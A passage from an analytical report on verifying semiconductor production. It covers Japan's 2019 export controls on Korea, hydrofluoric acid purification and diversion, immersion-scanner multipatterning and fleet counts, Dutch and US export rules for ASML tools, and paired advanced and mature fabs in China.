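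METI justified the controls by saying that trust between Japan and South Korea had been badly damaged and that there had been "inappropriate cases" in exports to Korea. It declined to describe these cases, saying they concerned individual companies' business. Takayama, in *An Update of Licensing Policies and Procedures on Export Controls for South Korea*, defended the measures as a way to reduce the risk of diversion, but conceded that nobody outside the government could say what the cases were.

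The Korean government thought the controls were really retaliation for a 2018 ruling in which Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese firms to compensate Koreans forced to work for them during colonial rule. METI denied any connection. Korea complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in September 2019, and when talks failed it revived the case the following June. The WTO set up a panel on 29 July 2020, according to Asia Economy's *Korea-Japan Engage in Full-Scale Legal Battle Over Export Controls at WTO*. Korea argued there that the licences caused needless delay and cost. Japan replied that Korea was attacking the basis of international efforts against weapons proliferation, as Kim reported in *Japan "WTO Export Restriction Panel Established, Deeply Disappointed"*.

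The panel never ruled on Korea's complaint. METI's *Japan-Korea Export Control Policy Dialogue Held* (2023) announced, after three days of talks in March 2023, that Korea had improved its export controls and that bulk licences would return. The licences returned on 23 March, and Korea completed the withdrawal of its complaint the same day, according to The Korea Times (2023). Japan's cabinet decided in June to put Korea back on the preferential list, though METI still had not explained the inappropriate cases.

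### The claims about diversion

CISTEC listed the incidents it presumed were behind the measures, and the best documented is the re-export of acid to China. Korean chipmakers had sent some of their Japanese acid to their own Chinese plants under Korean government licences. CISTEC objected that Japan had approved the exports for use in Korea, so the companies also needed Japan's permission. If CISTEC is right, somebody broke the terms of a licence, but the acid was hardly hidden, since Korea recorded 4,050 tonnes leaving and China recorded 4,000 arriving. The 50-tonne difference may be only rounding, but even that much would supply the reference fab for more than six months at 1.5 kg per wafer.

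Another claim concerned acid that Korean firms had supposedly returned to Japan as defective. Korean statistics showed 39,650 kg going back, while Japanese statistics showed 120 kg arriving. A Korean member of parliament demanded an investigation, and CISTEC pointed out that returns needed no Korean licence and could therefore disguise illegal exports. The missing 39.5 tonnes would supply the reference fab for about five months. But statistical offices don't always record returned goods under the same heading as new ones, which could explain the whole gap. Comparing the two companies' shipping papers would probably have resolved the discrepancy.

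Itsunori Onodera, a senior politician in Japan's ruling party, made a much larger claim. According to CISTEC's summary, he said that about 70 of every 100 units of exported HF appeared to be for production, and that Korea had not answered questions about the other 30. Thirty per cent of 2018 exports would be 11,000 tonnes, enough to supply the reference fab for more than a century. Onodera probably meant his figures only as an illustration. Re-exports to China would explain 11 of the 30 units, and stocks and waste might explain many of the others.

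CISTEC also cited 156 cases since 2015 in which Korean firms had exported sensitive goods without permission. Two involved hydrofluoric acid, one shipped to Vietnam and the other to the United Arab Emirates. These cases show that some goods got past Korean controls, but they come from the Korean government's own list of detected violations, which doesn't show how many it missed.

The most serious allegation was that HF had reached North Korea, which could use it to make chemical weapons. Koichi Hagiuda, another senior member of the ruling party, raised this concern within days of the announcement. South Korea's industry minister replied that his ministry had found no evidence of Japanese HF going to any country under UN sanctions (Kim 2019, *Japan's claims that key material gets funneled into N. Korea 'groundless'*). South Korea then proposed that the UN or another international body investigate,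 DW reported. In The Korea Post, a South Korean lawmaker used CISTEC's data to argue that the known smuggling of HF to North Korea had started in Japan. CISTEC's list of incidents includes no HF shipment from South Korea to the North.

Events after July showed that the chip industry could absorb a large gap in supply. Japanese exports of HF to Korea fell by 83.7 per cent between June and July, to 479 tonnes (The Japan Times, 2019). The June figure must have been about 2,900 tonnes, so the shortfall in one month equalled 27 years of supply for the reference fab. *Japan's Exports of Hydrogen Fluoride to Korea Soared 838 Times* (Kwon) reports a recovery to 794 tonnes in December, which implies that exports in November were only about one tonne. Yet Korea's industry ministry said in October, in a statement quoted by CISTEC, that it had no reports of damage to production. The fabs must have drawn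 on stocks and other suppliers. An inspector estimating acid use from chip output would need to know about both.

### What a missing shipment could show

Japan required licences for most HF for chipmaking, according to CISTEC's *On the Update of the Application of Export Controls to the Republic of Korea* (2019). Among photoresists and fluorinated polyimides, it required them only for EUV lithography resists and a few types of polyimide, which CISTEC estimated made up less than 1 per cent of the trade.

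If a shipment of HF disappeared, a verifier could conclude that somebody had used it, sold it or lost it outside the terms of the licence. The buyer might be a chip fab, or just as well a panel plant, a solar factory or a weapons programme. The disappearance would not indicate leading-edge logic production in particular, because mature-node fabs use HF to dissolve the same oxide.

Fluorinated polyimide has fewer uses. It is transparent and heat-resistant, which suits it to flexible OLED displays such as those in folding phones. Japanese firms had about 90 per cent of the market, according to M&Online's *意外と知られていない韓国経済制裁の対象となる「3品目」とは* (2019). Takayama adds that the aerospace industry uses it. A missing shipment could therefore suggest an undeclared display line or aerospace work. It would be poor evidence of an AI chip fab, because a fab does not need the material to make transistors or wiring.

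Even honest buyers can order a specialized product like polyimide at irregular intervals. No exporter applied for a polyimide licence between July and mid-September 2019, which Korean politicians might have mistaken for a blockade. According to CISTEC, the buyers needed no deliveries in those months. METI approved the first applications in about 15 days.

EUV resist is useful only to someone with an EUV scanner, so a missing shipment would point to an undeclared production line or research machine. It would not show what the line made, since makers of memory and phone processors also use EUV. Finding no resist missing would prove little, because a 7 nm fab that relies on immersion scanners never buys EUV resist.

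Ordinary customs data would not show the loss of such a shipment. Korea imported $367 million of photoresist from Japan in 2021, according to Asia Economy. If the controlled types still made up less than 1 per cent of that, they were worth under $3.7 million. Total imports had grown by $39 million in a year. METI could follow the EUV resist only because it had a licence application for each contract.

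### From ordinary acid to the purest grade

Manufacturers make crude HF by heating fluorspar with sulphuric acid:

CaF2 + H2SO4 → 2 HF + CaSO4

The crude gas contains water, sulphur dioxide, silicon tetrafluoride and traces of arsenic, phosphorus and metals. Distillation removes most of these, but arsenic is harder to remove because its trifluoride tends to evaporate with the HF. The producer oxidizes the arsenic to a form that stays behind as a salt, then distils the HF again. Finally, the producer dissolves the gas in ultrapure water and filters out the particles.

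The chemistry is old, but keeping hydrogen fluoride pure is difficult because it attacks glass and picks up metal from ordinary pipes. Everything it touches, including the drums that carry it to the fab, needs a lining of very clean fluorinated plastic. The producer must also be able to measure impurities at a few parts per trillion to know whether a batch is good.

Korea's experience gives some idea of how long this takes. On 2 January 2020, six months after the controls began, the industry minister visited Soulbrain, a Korean company that could now mass-produce hydrofluoric acid of twelve-nines purity (taken literally, one part per trillion of impurity), according to Moon in *Korea Achieves First Self-Reliance in 'Hydrofluoric Acid'*. The claim came with a government publicity event, and the ability to make the acid does not prove that every fab accepted it for its most sensitive steps.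 Soulbrain was also an established supplier of chip and display materials, so a beginner would need more than six months.

The import figures support the claim that Japanese acid lost market share. Asia Economy's *Due to the semiconductor boom* gives totals for chip-grade HF, ETNews reports the fall between 2019 and 2020, and Li (2022) gives China's share. The 2022 row comes from OEC, a trade-data website, and may also cover lower grades. Some entries are calculated from the others.

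| Year | From Japan ($ million) | All imports ($ million) | Japan's share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 66.8 | 159.5 | 42% | 52% |
| 2019 | 36.3 | 113 | 32% | 51% |
| 2020 | 9.4 | 72.9 | 13% | 75% |
| 2021 | 12.5 | 82.0 (to November) | 14% (to November) | 70% |
| 2022 | 13.1 | 215 | 6% | 82% |

China's share rose sharply in 2020, but the value of Korea's imports from China fell from about $83 million in 2018 to $55 million in 2020, so the higher share doesn't show that Korea replaced the missing acid with Chinese supplies. Taiwan filled some of the gap at first. Kang reported that its share of Korea's imports rose from 5.7 per cent in July–October 2018 to 30 per cent in the same months of 2019. Total imports more than halved in value, most likely because Korean producers took over much of the purification, although lower prices may have contributed. *The Effects of Japan's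 2019 Export Control Measures* (Jeong, 2024), a student project, also found a shift from Japanese to Korean acid, which it inferred from trade data and Korea's memory-chip exports.

Photoresist was harder to replace than HF. Japan's share of Korean photoresist imports fell only from 92.9 per cent in the year before the controls to 84.9 per cent in 2020–21, according to Daum's *S. Korea's materials and components reliance on Japan declined across the board*. Because HF is the same molecule in every grade, a buyer can purify a cheaper grade. This does not work for a resist, because its maker tunes the recipe to a particular scanner and process.

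Grade therefore offers little protection against diversion by a state that can purify its own HF. At 1.5 kg of acid per wafer, the reference fab needs 45 tonnes of pure HF a year, or about 5 kg an hour. A small distillation plant inside a declared chemical works could produce that. The background demand would then be the country's entire HF market. If that were a million tonnes, which is probably conservative for China, a 2 per cent error in the account could hide about 1,500 reference fabs. Without purification, a similar error in the electronic-grade account would hide about 32.

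The state would still have to obtain the clean linings, drums and measuring instruments. Inspectors could ask about those, but drug companies and research laboratories buy much of the same equipment. Inspectors might learn more from the waste. A fab usually treats spent acid with lime, which turns the fluoride into a solid sludge. The reference fab's 45 tonnes of HF would produce roughly 90 tonnes of calcium fluoride a year, excluding water and excess lime. The operator of an isolated site would have to explain that sludge, but a panel plant next door would produce plenty of its own, which could hide the fab's.

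The other wet chemicals provide similar cover. Fertilizer makers use most of the world's sulphuric acid and ammonia, and paper mills bleach pulp with hydrogen peroxide. Producers can purify all three for chipmaking by distillation, by absorbing a clean gas in pure water, or by passing the liquid through resins and membranes. If the reference fab used 10 kg of sulphuric acid per wafer, it would need 600 tonnes a year, out of a world market of more than 200 million tonnes. Photoresist developer has few buyers outside electronics, but panel makers use large amounts of the same basic chemical as chip fabs, so buying it does not identify a chip fab either.

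### What chemical-weapons controls record

HF is a raw material for the nerve agent sarin, so governments were monitoring its export long before the dispute. The Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons materials, lists it. METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment* (2023) shows that Japan's regulations place HF under chemical weapons, and polyimide and resist under advanced materials and electronics.

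To apply for an individual licence, the exporter submits the contract and a certificate in which the buyer promises not to use the goods for military purposes or pass them on without consent. METI checks that the named buyer will use the material, manages its stock carefully and is not re-exporting it. CISTEC advised Korean firms to explain what they used each product for and why they needed the stock they held. If these records also included wafer starts, they would come close to the plant accounts that an AI agreement would need.

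But METI was looking for weapons and unauthorized re-exports. A declared chip fab that bought somewhat more acid than it needed could truthfully say it was making civilian chips, and METI would have had no reason to compare its purchases with its output. Bulk licences leave even the routine checks to the exporter. The controls also set a minimum concentration, generally 30 per cent, so exporters can ship more dilute acid without a licence.

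The controls cover exports, but the diversion considered here could take place entirely within one country. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for declarations and inspections at chemical plants, but HF is not on its schedules of controlled chemicals, and a state need not report how much it makes. China, which produces its own HF and is not a member of the Australia Group, could move 45 tonnes from a refrigerant plant to a hidden purifier without needing a licence from any foreign government.

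## Mature chips and the immersion scanner

An immersion scanner has no use outside chipmaking, so it has far fewer buyers than hydrofluoric acid or polysilicon. But makers of 28 nm chips buy the same models that can print 7 nm ones, so a purchase alone doesn't show which chips the buyer will make.

### One machine for two generations

The formula given earlier for display machines also sets the limit for chips. Engineers usually write it for the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a row of equal lines and gaps:

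half-pitch = k1 × λ / NA

An immersion scanner has a wavelength λ of 193 nm and an aperture NA of 1.35, which is possible only with the water because NA in air cannot exceed 1. The process factor k1 depends partly on the illumination angle and resist quality. A value of 0.28 is demanding but normal in production, and it gives 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or 40 nm. Even a perfect process cannot go below 36 nm in a single exposure, because at k1 below 0.25 the lens could not collect the two beams of light it needs to form an image of the lines.

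In a 28 nm chip, the finest wires are about 90 nm apart from centre to centre, a half-pitch of 45 nm. An immersion scanner can print them in one exposure. The best dry scanners, with a numerical aperture of 0.93, reach a half-pitch of only about 58 nm, so a 28 nm fab needs immersion for its finest layers.

In the 7 nm class, the finest wires are about 40 nm apart. The fins, upright strips of silicon that form the transistors, are about 30 nm apart. Their half-pitches are about 20 and 15 nm, well below the limit. A fab without EUV machines has to build each of these layers from several coarser patterns, which it can print with the same scanner used for 28 nm chips.

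### Building a fine pattern from coarse ones

The most direct method is to split the pattern between two masks. To make wires 40 nm apart, the fab first prints every second wire, 80 nm apart, and etches these lines into a hard film under the resist. It then coats the wafer with resist again, prints the other wires in the gaps and etches the film a second time. A final etch transfers the full pattern from the film to the layer below.

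This only works if the second exposure lands in the right place. With lines and gaps of 20 nm each, an error of 3 nm makes one gap 17 nm wide and the next 23 nm. Overlay, the accuracy with which a scanner places one pattern on top of another, limits how far a fab can take this method.

A second method relies less on overlay:

1. The fab prints temporary lines 80 nm apart and trims them to a width of 20 nm.
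2. It deposits an even film, 20 nm thick, over the tops and sides of the lines.
3. It etches straight down, which removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it standing on the sides.
4. It dissolves the temporary lines. Each one leaves two thin walls, called spacers, and the spacers are 40 nm apart.

The fab can halve the distance again by using the spacers as temporary lines and repeating the steps. This process, called quadruple patterning, can turn lines 120 nm apart into fins 30 nm apart. The spacing now depends mainly on the thickness of the film, which fabs control very well. But the method produces only long parallel lines, and the fab needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit. Such a layer might take one exposure for the lines and one to three for the cuts.

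### How many scanners the reference fab needs

*The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, estimates that making a 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps. The dozen or so most critical layers each need two to four exposures on an immersion scanner. That makes 24 to 48 immersion exposures per wafer, and 36 is a reasonable middle figure.

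There seems to be no public count of immersion exposures for 28 nm-class chips, but the dry scanner's limit allows an estimate. Immersion is probably needed for eight exposures: the outlines of the transistors, the gates, a cut through the gates, the contacts, and two levels of fine wiring with the holes that connect them. A chip with more levels of fine wiring might need twelve.

Fedasiuk and Torres put the speed of the common scanner models at 275 to 330 wafers an hour, and their ceiling at 2.4 million wafer passes a year. That ceiling is 275 wafers an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year. Real scanners stop for maintenance and breakdowns, wait for wafers, and repeat exposures that went wrong. At 60 per cent of the ceiling, a scanner makes about 120,000 passes a month. A less experienced fab might manage 40 per cent, or 80,000.

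| Immersion exposures per wafer | Reference fab's exposures a month | Scanners at 60% | Scanners at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 120,000 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 180,000 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 48 | 240,000 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Two machines might be enough, but one breakdown would then halve production, so the calculations below assume three. Fedasiuk and Torres value about 90 machines at $5–7 billion in total, so three would cost roughly $170–230 million. The fab would also need about two dry scanners for the coarser layers.

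The same arithmetic supports two of the report's claims, both of which imply that something other than scanners is limiting Chinese production. Fedasiuk and Torres expect China's scanners to be able to print the 1.6 million dies that Huawei wanted in 2026. At 80 candidate dies per wafer and a yield of 30 per cent, that takes about 67,000 wafers, less than a year's work for two scanners. They also estimate that 90 scanners could sustain several million 7 nm wafer starts. At 36 exposures per wafer and 60 per cent of the ceiling, that many scanners could process 3.6 million wafers a year, five times SMIC's expected advanced capacity for 2026.

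### Whether three machines could go missing

ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, has sold a growing share of its immersion scanners to China. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP based partly on data from the toolmakers, puts that share at 26 per cent of units in 2022, 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024, so about 90 went to China.

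Later deliveries are less certain. ASML shipped 131 immersion systems worldwide in 2025, according to Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that it shipped 45 in the third quarter of 2026, when China accounted for 23 per cent of equipment sales by value. China can't buy EUV machines, which brought in nearly half of those sales, so it must have bought about 45 per cent of the other equipment by value. If its share of immersion scanners was the same, it received about 20 that quarter.

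IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports more than 300 ASML systems operating in China. That figure probably covers only immersion scanners, because China received about 250 deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, dry and immersion, in 2024 alone.

An inspector could not tell from wafer output whether 300 scanners was the right number. Suppose that China's fabs start 2.4 million 300 mm wafers a month, that SMIC's 60,000 advanced wafers take 36 immersion exposures each, and that the rest average eight. Those roughly 21 million exposures a month would occupy 173 scanners at 60 per cent of the ceiling and 260 at 40 per cent. The difference is 87 scanners, enough for 29 reference fabs. The average of eight is doubtful too, since wafers with coarse patterns need no immersion exposures and some memory chips need many more than eight. Fabs also own scanners that they don't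 yet use. According to IO+, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

Counting the machines works much better. Each has a serial number, and ASML knows what it has shipped. If three of 300 scanners were missing and inspectors checked 62 at random, they would have an even chance of finding that at least one was missing. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to check 189. Checking all 300 would be simpler, because they are in a limited number of large fabs. The state would then have to explain each absence, perhaps by claiming that it had broken up a machine for parts, and inspectors could ask to see the remains.

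Maintenance provides a second check. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an expert who says the machines need service from ASML about every six months. IO+ reports that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without it. A hidden fab that called in ASML's engineers would reveal the scanner's location to them. Otherwise, it would need its own specialists and spare parts, and it might take the parts from declared machines.

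Chinese-made scanners would escape both checks, and only the state that wanted to hide them would have a complete record of them. Sterling relays a report that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, plans to make five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. They will probably be slower and less accurate than ASML's, but even if the reference fab needed six instead of three, the planned 2027 output would supply three such fabs.

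A state could also leave every scanner in place and divert some of the scanners' time to hidden wafers. A fleet of 300 could do the work of three extra scanners by running 1 per cent more, which nobody would notice. However, the hidden wafers would then have to pass through declared fabs, where they would leave traces.

### What a mature fab uses when it prints finer chips

The two products differ most in the steps that split patterns. The table compares them per wafer, using the estimates above. The figures for all lithography steps at 28 nm and for resist per coat are assumptions.

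| Per wafer | 28 nm | 7 nm without EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography steps of all kinds | About 45 | More than 80 |
| Immersion exposures | 8 | 36 |
| Immersion resist, at 1.5 ml per coat | 12 ml | 54 ml |
| Extra etches to combine split patterns | None or one | At least 24 |
| Spacer films used only for patterning | None | Several |

Every additional exposure needs another coat of resist and usually another etch. Each round of spacers adds a film deposition and about two etches. A fab that moves to 7 nm therefore buys more etching gas and NF3 without starting any more wafers.

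These differences help only a little at the national level. The reference fab's 180,000 exposures are 0.9 per cent of China's estimated 21 million, compared with its 0.2 per cent share of wafer starts. Under the usual detection standard, more than seven reference fabs could still go undetected in an account with a 2 per cent error. The same holds for immersion resist, if fabs use it in proportion to exposures.

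In a single plant, the signal is strong. Take a fab that declares 50,000 wafer starts a month, all of 28 nm chips.

| Case | Wafers started | All lithography steps | Immersion exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| As declared | 50,000 | 2,250,000 | 400,000 |
| Hidden line adds 5,000 7 nm wafers | 55,000 (+10%) | 2,650,000 (+18%) | 580,000 (+45%) |
| Fab switches 5,000 wafers to 7 nm | 50,000 (no change) | 2,425,000 (+8%) | 540,000 (+35%) |

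With an error of 10 per cent in the expected number of immersion exposures, the smallest detectable diversion would be an increase of 33 per cent, so inspectors could reliably catch both cases. A wafer account would entirely miss the switch in the last row. That row applies only to a fab that declares nothing finer than 28 nm, not to one that already makes 7 nm phone chips.

False declarations also become harder to sustain. The fab can hide 5,000 extra wafers in the wafer account by declaring 5,000 mature wafers it never made. But if those were 28 nm wafers, they would explain only 40,000 of the 180,000 immersion exposures. To explain them all, the fab would have to invent 22,500 wafers, and its wafer purchases would be far too low to match. It could instead blame repeated exposures, since fabs strip and reprint misaligned patterns, but it would have to claim it was redoing almost half its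 work.

Inspectors could get the number of exposures from the scanner's own log, which records each wafer and mask, or estimate it from deliveries of resist. The resist figure would be less exact, but it depends on an outside supplier, and resist spoils within months, so a fab can't stockpile years' worth before an agreement starts. Inspectors could also check the number of machines. A fab that starts 50,000 28 nm wafers a month needs about four immersion scanners at 60 per cent of the ceiling. Ten would be hard to justify without an expansion plan.

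Excess exposures would show that the fab was printing finer patterns than it had declared, or running many exposures it did not need. They would not show that it was making AI chips. Chips of the 14 nm class need some double patterning, and memory makers use spacers heavily, so the fab could have switched to either product without telling the inspectors. Inspectors could settle the question by taking a wafer from the line and examining a cross-section under an electron microscope, where wires 40 nm apart are easy to distinguish from wires 90 nm apart.

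### How export lists draw the line

Governments have tried to separate the two uses by the machine's specification. A resolution limit can separate immersion scanners from dry ones, but not the two uses, because the same scanner prints both generations. The US list covers 193 nm machines whose smallest printable feature, calculated with k1 set at 0.25, is 45 nm or less. That size is 36 nm for immersion scanners, which are covered, and 52 nm for dry scanners, which are not.

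Export control lists sort immersion scanners by dedicated chuck overlay, the error between two patterns when the same wafer stage in the same machine holds the wafer both times. This is a sensible measure, since poor overlay ruins patterns split across several exposures. Under US rules issued in October 2023, scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less need a licence for all of China, while those between 1.5 and 2.4 nm need one only if they are going to an advanced fab. Japan, where Nikon makes immersion scanners, tightened its own list in July 2023 and appears to use the same 1.5 nm limit.

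The Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's NXT:2000i and newer models in September 2023. The 2000i has an overlay of about 1.4 nm. The model below it, the 1980i, has an overlay of about 1.6 nm, which initially put it outside the Dutch rule by a tenth of a nanometre. According to the House Select Committee, Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while those for the newer 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. The buyers said the machines were for coarser chips, but the committee considers the 1980i capable of 7 nm production at lower efficiency and yield.

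On 6 September 2024 the Netherlands extended its licence requirement to the 1970i and 1980i. Trade minister Reinette Klever said technological developments had increased the safety risks of exporting these machines, according to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024). The immediate effect was mostly administrative. ASML would now apply for licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). Sales to many Chinese fabs continued. CNAS wrote in December 2025 that only the most advanced immersion tools were banned from all of China, and the bans on older ones applied to particular companies.

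A specification is also easier to get around than it looks. Fedasiuk and Torres write that Chinese firms have upgraded machines after legal delivery, so a machine's overlay may be tighter in use than it was at export. Manufacturers can also offer machines that the limits don't cover. ASML was reportedly preparing to revive an older immersion model, the NXT:1965i, for Chinese customers from late 2026, with an overlay apparently loose enough to be permitted. And a licence for a mature fab rests on the assumption that the machine will serve only that fab, which is doubtful at SMIC. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that an overhead track there links an advanced building to a mature one.

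An AI agreement could use the 45 nm resolution test, instead of the overlay limits, to decide which machines to register. That would cover every immersion scanner, whatever its overlay or declared purpose. Registration wouldn't prevent anyone from making mature chips, so there would be less reason to exempt machines.

### The argument over the loophole

In their April 2026 report, Fedasiuk and Torres argue that export controls depend too heavily on what buyers declare. They recommend rules based on what a tool can make, a presumption that the United States and its allies will refuse exports to China, and an end to servicing capable machines already there. They say the rules would still let some immersion scanners through.

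All modern immersion scanners have the same wavelength and almost the same aperture, so only overlay and speed distinguish them, and the existing export control lists already use overlay. A limit loose enough to cover the 1980i would cover the machine that Chinese fabs buy for 28 nm chips. Fedasiuk and Torres may be right that the risk justifies this, but their proposal would restrict mature chip production along with advanced production.

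ASML's replies mostly concern how old its machines are and what they are used for. The company said in January 2023 that its Chinese business was ["predominantly directed at mature nodes"]. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Reuters in May 2026 that the DUV tools it sells to China use technology from 2015, "eight generations of chip technology ago", as relayed by the Chinese newspaper Global Times. But a machine's age does not determine what it can print. ASML advertises that the 1980Di "addresses multiple patterning requirements" in a product brief quoted in Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines*. The company doesn't seem to have denied that such scanners can make 7 nm chips.

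In October 2026 ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, attributed Chinese demand to mainstream logic, memory and new fabs, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026). This could well be true, but it doesn't answer the critics, because advanced production needs so few scanners. SMIC's whole advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month would occupy about 18 scanners, or 6 per cent of a fleet of 300. Nearly all of China's scanners could therefore be making ordinary chips while the rest printed all of its 7 nm wafers.

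The US Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would press allies to tighten their export controls. As introduced in April 2026, the bill covered every immersion scanner regardless of performance. The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China* reports that a House committee approved a narrower version, under which US agencies would identify the critical equipment. TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review* describes the revised bill as still aimed at immersion scanners. By mid-October neither chamber had passed it. Dassen, ASML's CFO, argued that limits on immersion technology might slow China but would not stop it from developing its own machines.

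In November 2026 the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Dutch rules still allowed ASML to service scanners there. A ban on servicing would make a hidden fab harder to keep running, but it would also end the visits through which an outside company learns where the machines are and whether they still work.

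## Advanced and mature fabs side by side

A scanner's service record shows which site the machine is on, but some sites in China hold two fabs, only one of which is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters need a licence to ship US equipment to the listed fab, while the other can buy far more freely.

### Four reported cases

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel et al., October 2024) describes the best-known pair, two SMIC buildings joined by a bridge with an overhead wafer track. One building is on the Entity List and works on advanced logic. The other can import equipment because it is supposed to run only older processes. Patel and colleagues conclude that the two are effectively one fab.

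Satellite images can show the bridge but not a track inside it, so the claim that there is a track relies on SemiAnalysis alone. SemiAnalysis infers that restricted wafers cross the bridge, and phrases this as a rhetorical question. It is unclear whether machines in the second building help to make SMIC's 7 nm chips.

The next pair is in Shenzhen. PXW (Pengxinwei), a maker of advanced logic with close ties to Huawei, has been on the Entity List since December 2022. Patel and colleagues found that Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted startup, was building a cleanroom across the street. Satellite images can show the building's location and construction progress, but not what it will make. The claim that Pengjin would share its machines with PXW is again an inference.

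Pengjin's stated product can at least be checked against its equipment orders. Pengjin is supposed to make gallium nitride devices, which most producers build on wafers of 200 mm or less, with much larger features than a processor's. An order from Pengjin for 300 mm machines suited to 7 nm chips would therefore need an explanation. A neighbour that claimed to make 28 nm logic could order the same machines without attracting attention.

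In the remaining pair from the article, a new fab owned by Pensun stands next to SMIC. The only evidence is that the two are neighbours and that one was listed and the other was not. Pensun appears to be the company that the House Select Committee on the CCP calls Shenzhen Pengxinxu Technology, or PST. Its location suggests SMIC as its partner, but if Pensun is PST, ownership records connect it to PXW instead.

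None of these companies seems to have publicly answered the claims. SMIC has long denied working for the Chinese military, but that is a different allegation.

In a more recent case, advanced and mature lines are reportedly in the same fab. In April 2026, the US government ordered several toolmakers to halt some shipments to two sites of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, according to The Straits Times' *US orders chip equipment makers to halt some shipments*. Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026), another version of the same Reuters story, identifies one site as Fab 6 in Shanghai. The company's website describes Fab 6 as a 28/22 nm plant. Reuters's unnamed sources said that work on 7 nm chips began there in 2025 and that the company planned to start with a few thousand wafers a month, which is about the size of the reference fab. Hua Hong did not immediately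 respond to Reuters.

### Huawei's reported network

US officials and analysts describe the Shenzhen sites as part of a network of fabs that Huawei directs without openly owning. According to the House Select Committee, a city government investment company owns PXW, PST, the memory maker SwaySure and the chip-equipment maker SiCarrier, which reportedly supported Hua Hong's 7 nm work.

Shared ownership makes cooperation easy, but it is evidence of control by the city, not by Huawei. The evidence for Huawei's role comes more from press reports and from its investments in more than 60 Chinese chip companies since 2019. In October 2024 the committee's leaders wrote only that the network "appears to include" PST, SwaySure and a third company, SiEn, but their report a year later was more definite.

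Patel and colleagues estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That would have made the network the world's fourth-largest buyer. The estimate depends on which companies are counted as part of the network, so any mistake about Huawei's role would affect it.

### What a purchase record no longer shows

An invoice or export licence lists a machine's buyer and delivery address. On a shared site, where the machine can go after delivery depends on how the buildings are connected.

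If a track joins the two fabs, wafers can be sent to the machine while it stays where its licence says, so an inventory would show no machines missing. Fabs move 300 mm wafers in sealed boxes of 25, so the reference fab's 5,000 wafers a month would fill 200 boxes. If every box crossed the bridge for each of its 36 immersion exposures, there would be 7,200 visits a month, or about ten an hour. Transport systems in large fabs handle thousands of moves an hour, so the track could easily carry this traffic.

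This kind of sharing is awkward when a street separates the fabs, because someone would have to drive boxes back and forth without contaminating them. Moving the machine once would be easier. Patel and colleagues point out that a buyer can have equipment delivered to a warehouse and later install it in any fab, listed or not. Gas cylinders and drums of acid are even easier to move.

Shared utilities make it harder to tell how much each fab uses, even if nobody moves anything by hand. A gas company often builds one plant to pipe nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen to several fabs in an industrial park. Suppose a site has a mature building that starts 50,000 wafers a month and an advanced one that starts 20,000 for phone processors. Assume for simplicity that both use the same amount of gas per wafer. If the advanced building has its own meter with a 2 per cent error, the smallest detectable diversion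 there is enough gas for about 1,300 wafers a month. If one meter with the same relative error covers the whole site, the smallest detectable diversion is enough for 4,600, so the reference fab would be only just detectable.

National figures for equipment spending are too imprecise to reliably reveal a fab as small as the reference fab. The five largest toolmakers earned $38 billion from China in 2024, according to the House Select Committee. Assuming 7 nm equipment costs $200 million for each thousand wafers of monthly capacity, the reference fab's machines would cost $1 billion. A 2 per cent error in the $38 billion would be $760 million, about three-quarters of that cost.

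### How the buyers changed

Commerce added PST, SwaySure and SiEn to the Entity List in December 2024, a little over a month after *Fab Whack-A-Mole* appeared. PXW had already been on the list for two years. An Entity Listing means that the US government considers a company's activities contrary to national security or foreign policy, but it is not a public finding that a particular machine was moved between neighboring fabs.

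The committee's sales data from the toolmakers show what happened in between. They use a broader category of "restricted" companies, which covers companies on at least one of three US government lists and their affiliates. The table splits the China revenue of Lam Research, a US maker of etching and deposition machines, by buyer status. The committee gives the first row and the sum of the first two, and the other figures follow from those.

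| Lam's buyers in China | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Already restricted at the time of sale | $1.3 billion (29%) | $0.4 billion (7%) |
| Restricted later, by February 2025 | $0.4 billion (10%) | $3.3 billion (52%) |
| Not restricted by February 2025 | $2.7 billion (61%) | $2.6 billion (41%) |

All of Lam's growth in China came from companies that the US government had not yet restricted but soon would. The committee thinks Lam may have redirected sales from restricted companies to substitutes, but the new fabs may have reached the stage when they needed equipment. Lam's finance chief, Douglas Bettinger, told investors that its largest Chinese customer, a flash memory maker, had dropped out in 2023 and that the later growth came from "a different mix entirely". So the new buyers were not just making the old customer's product under another name. The committee did not look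 for illegal sales and does not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

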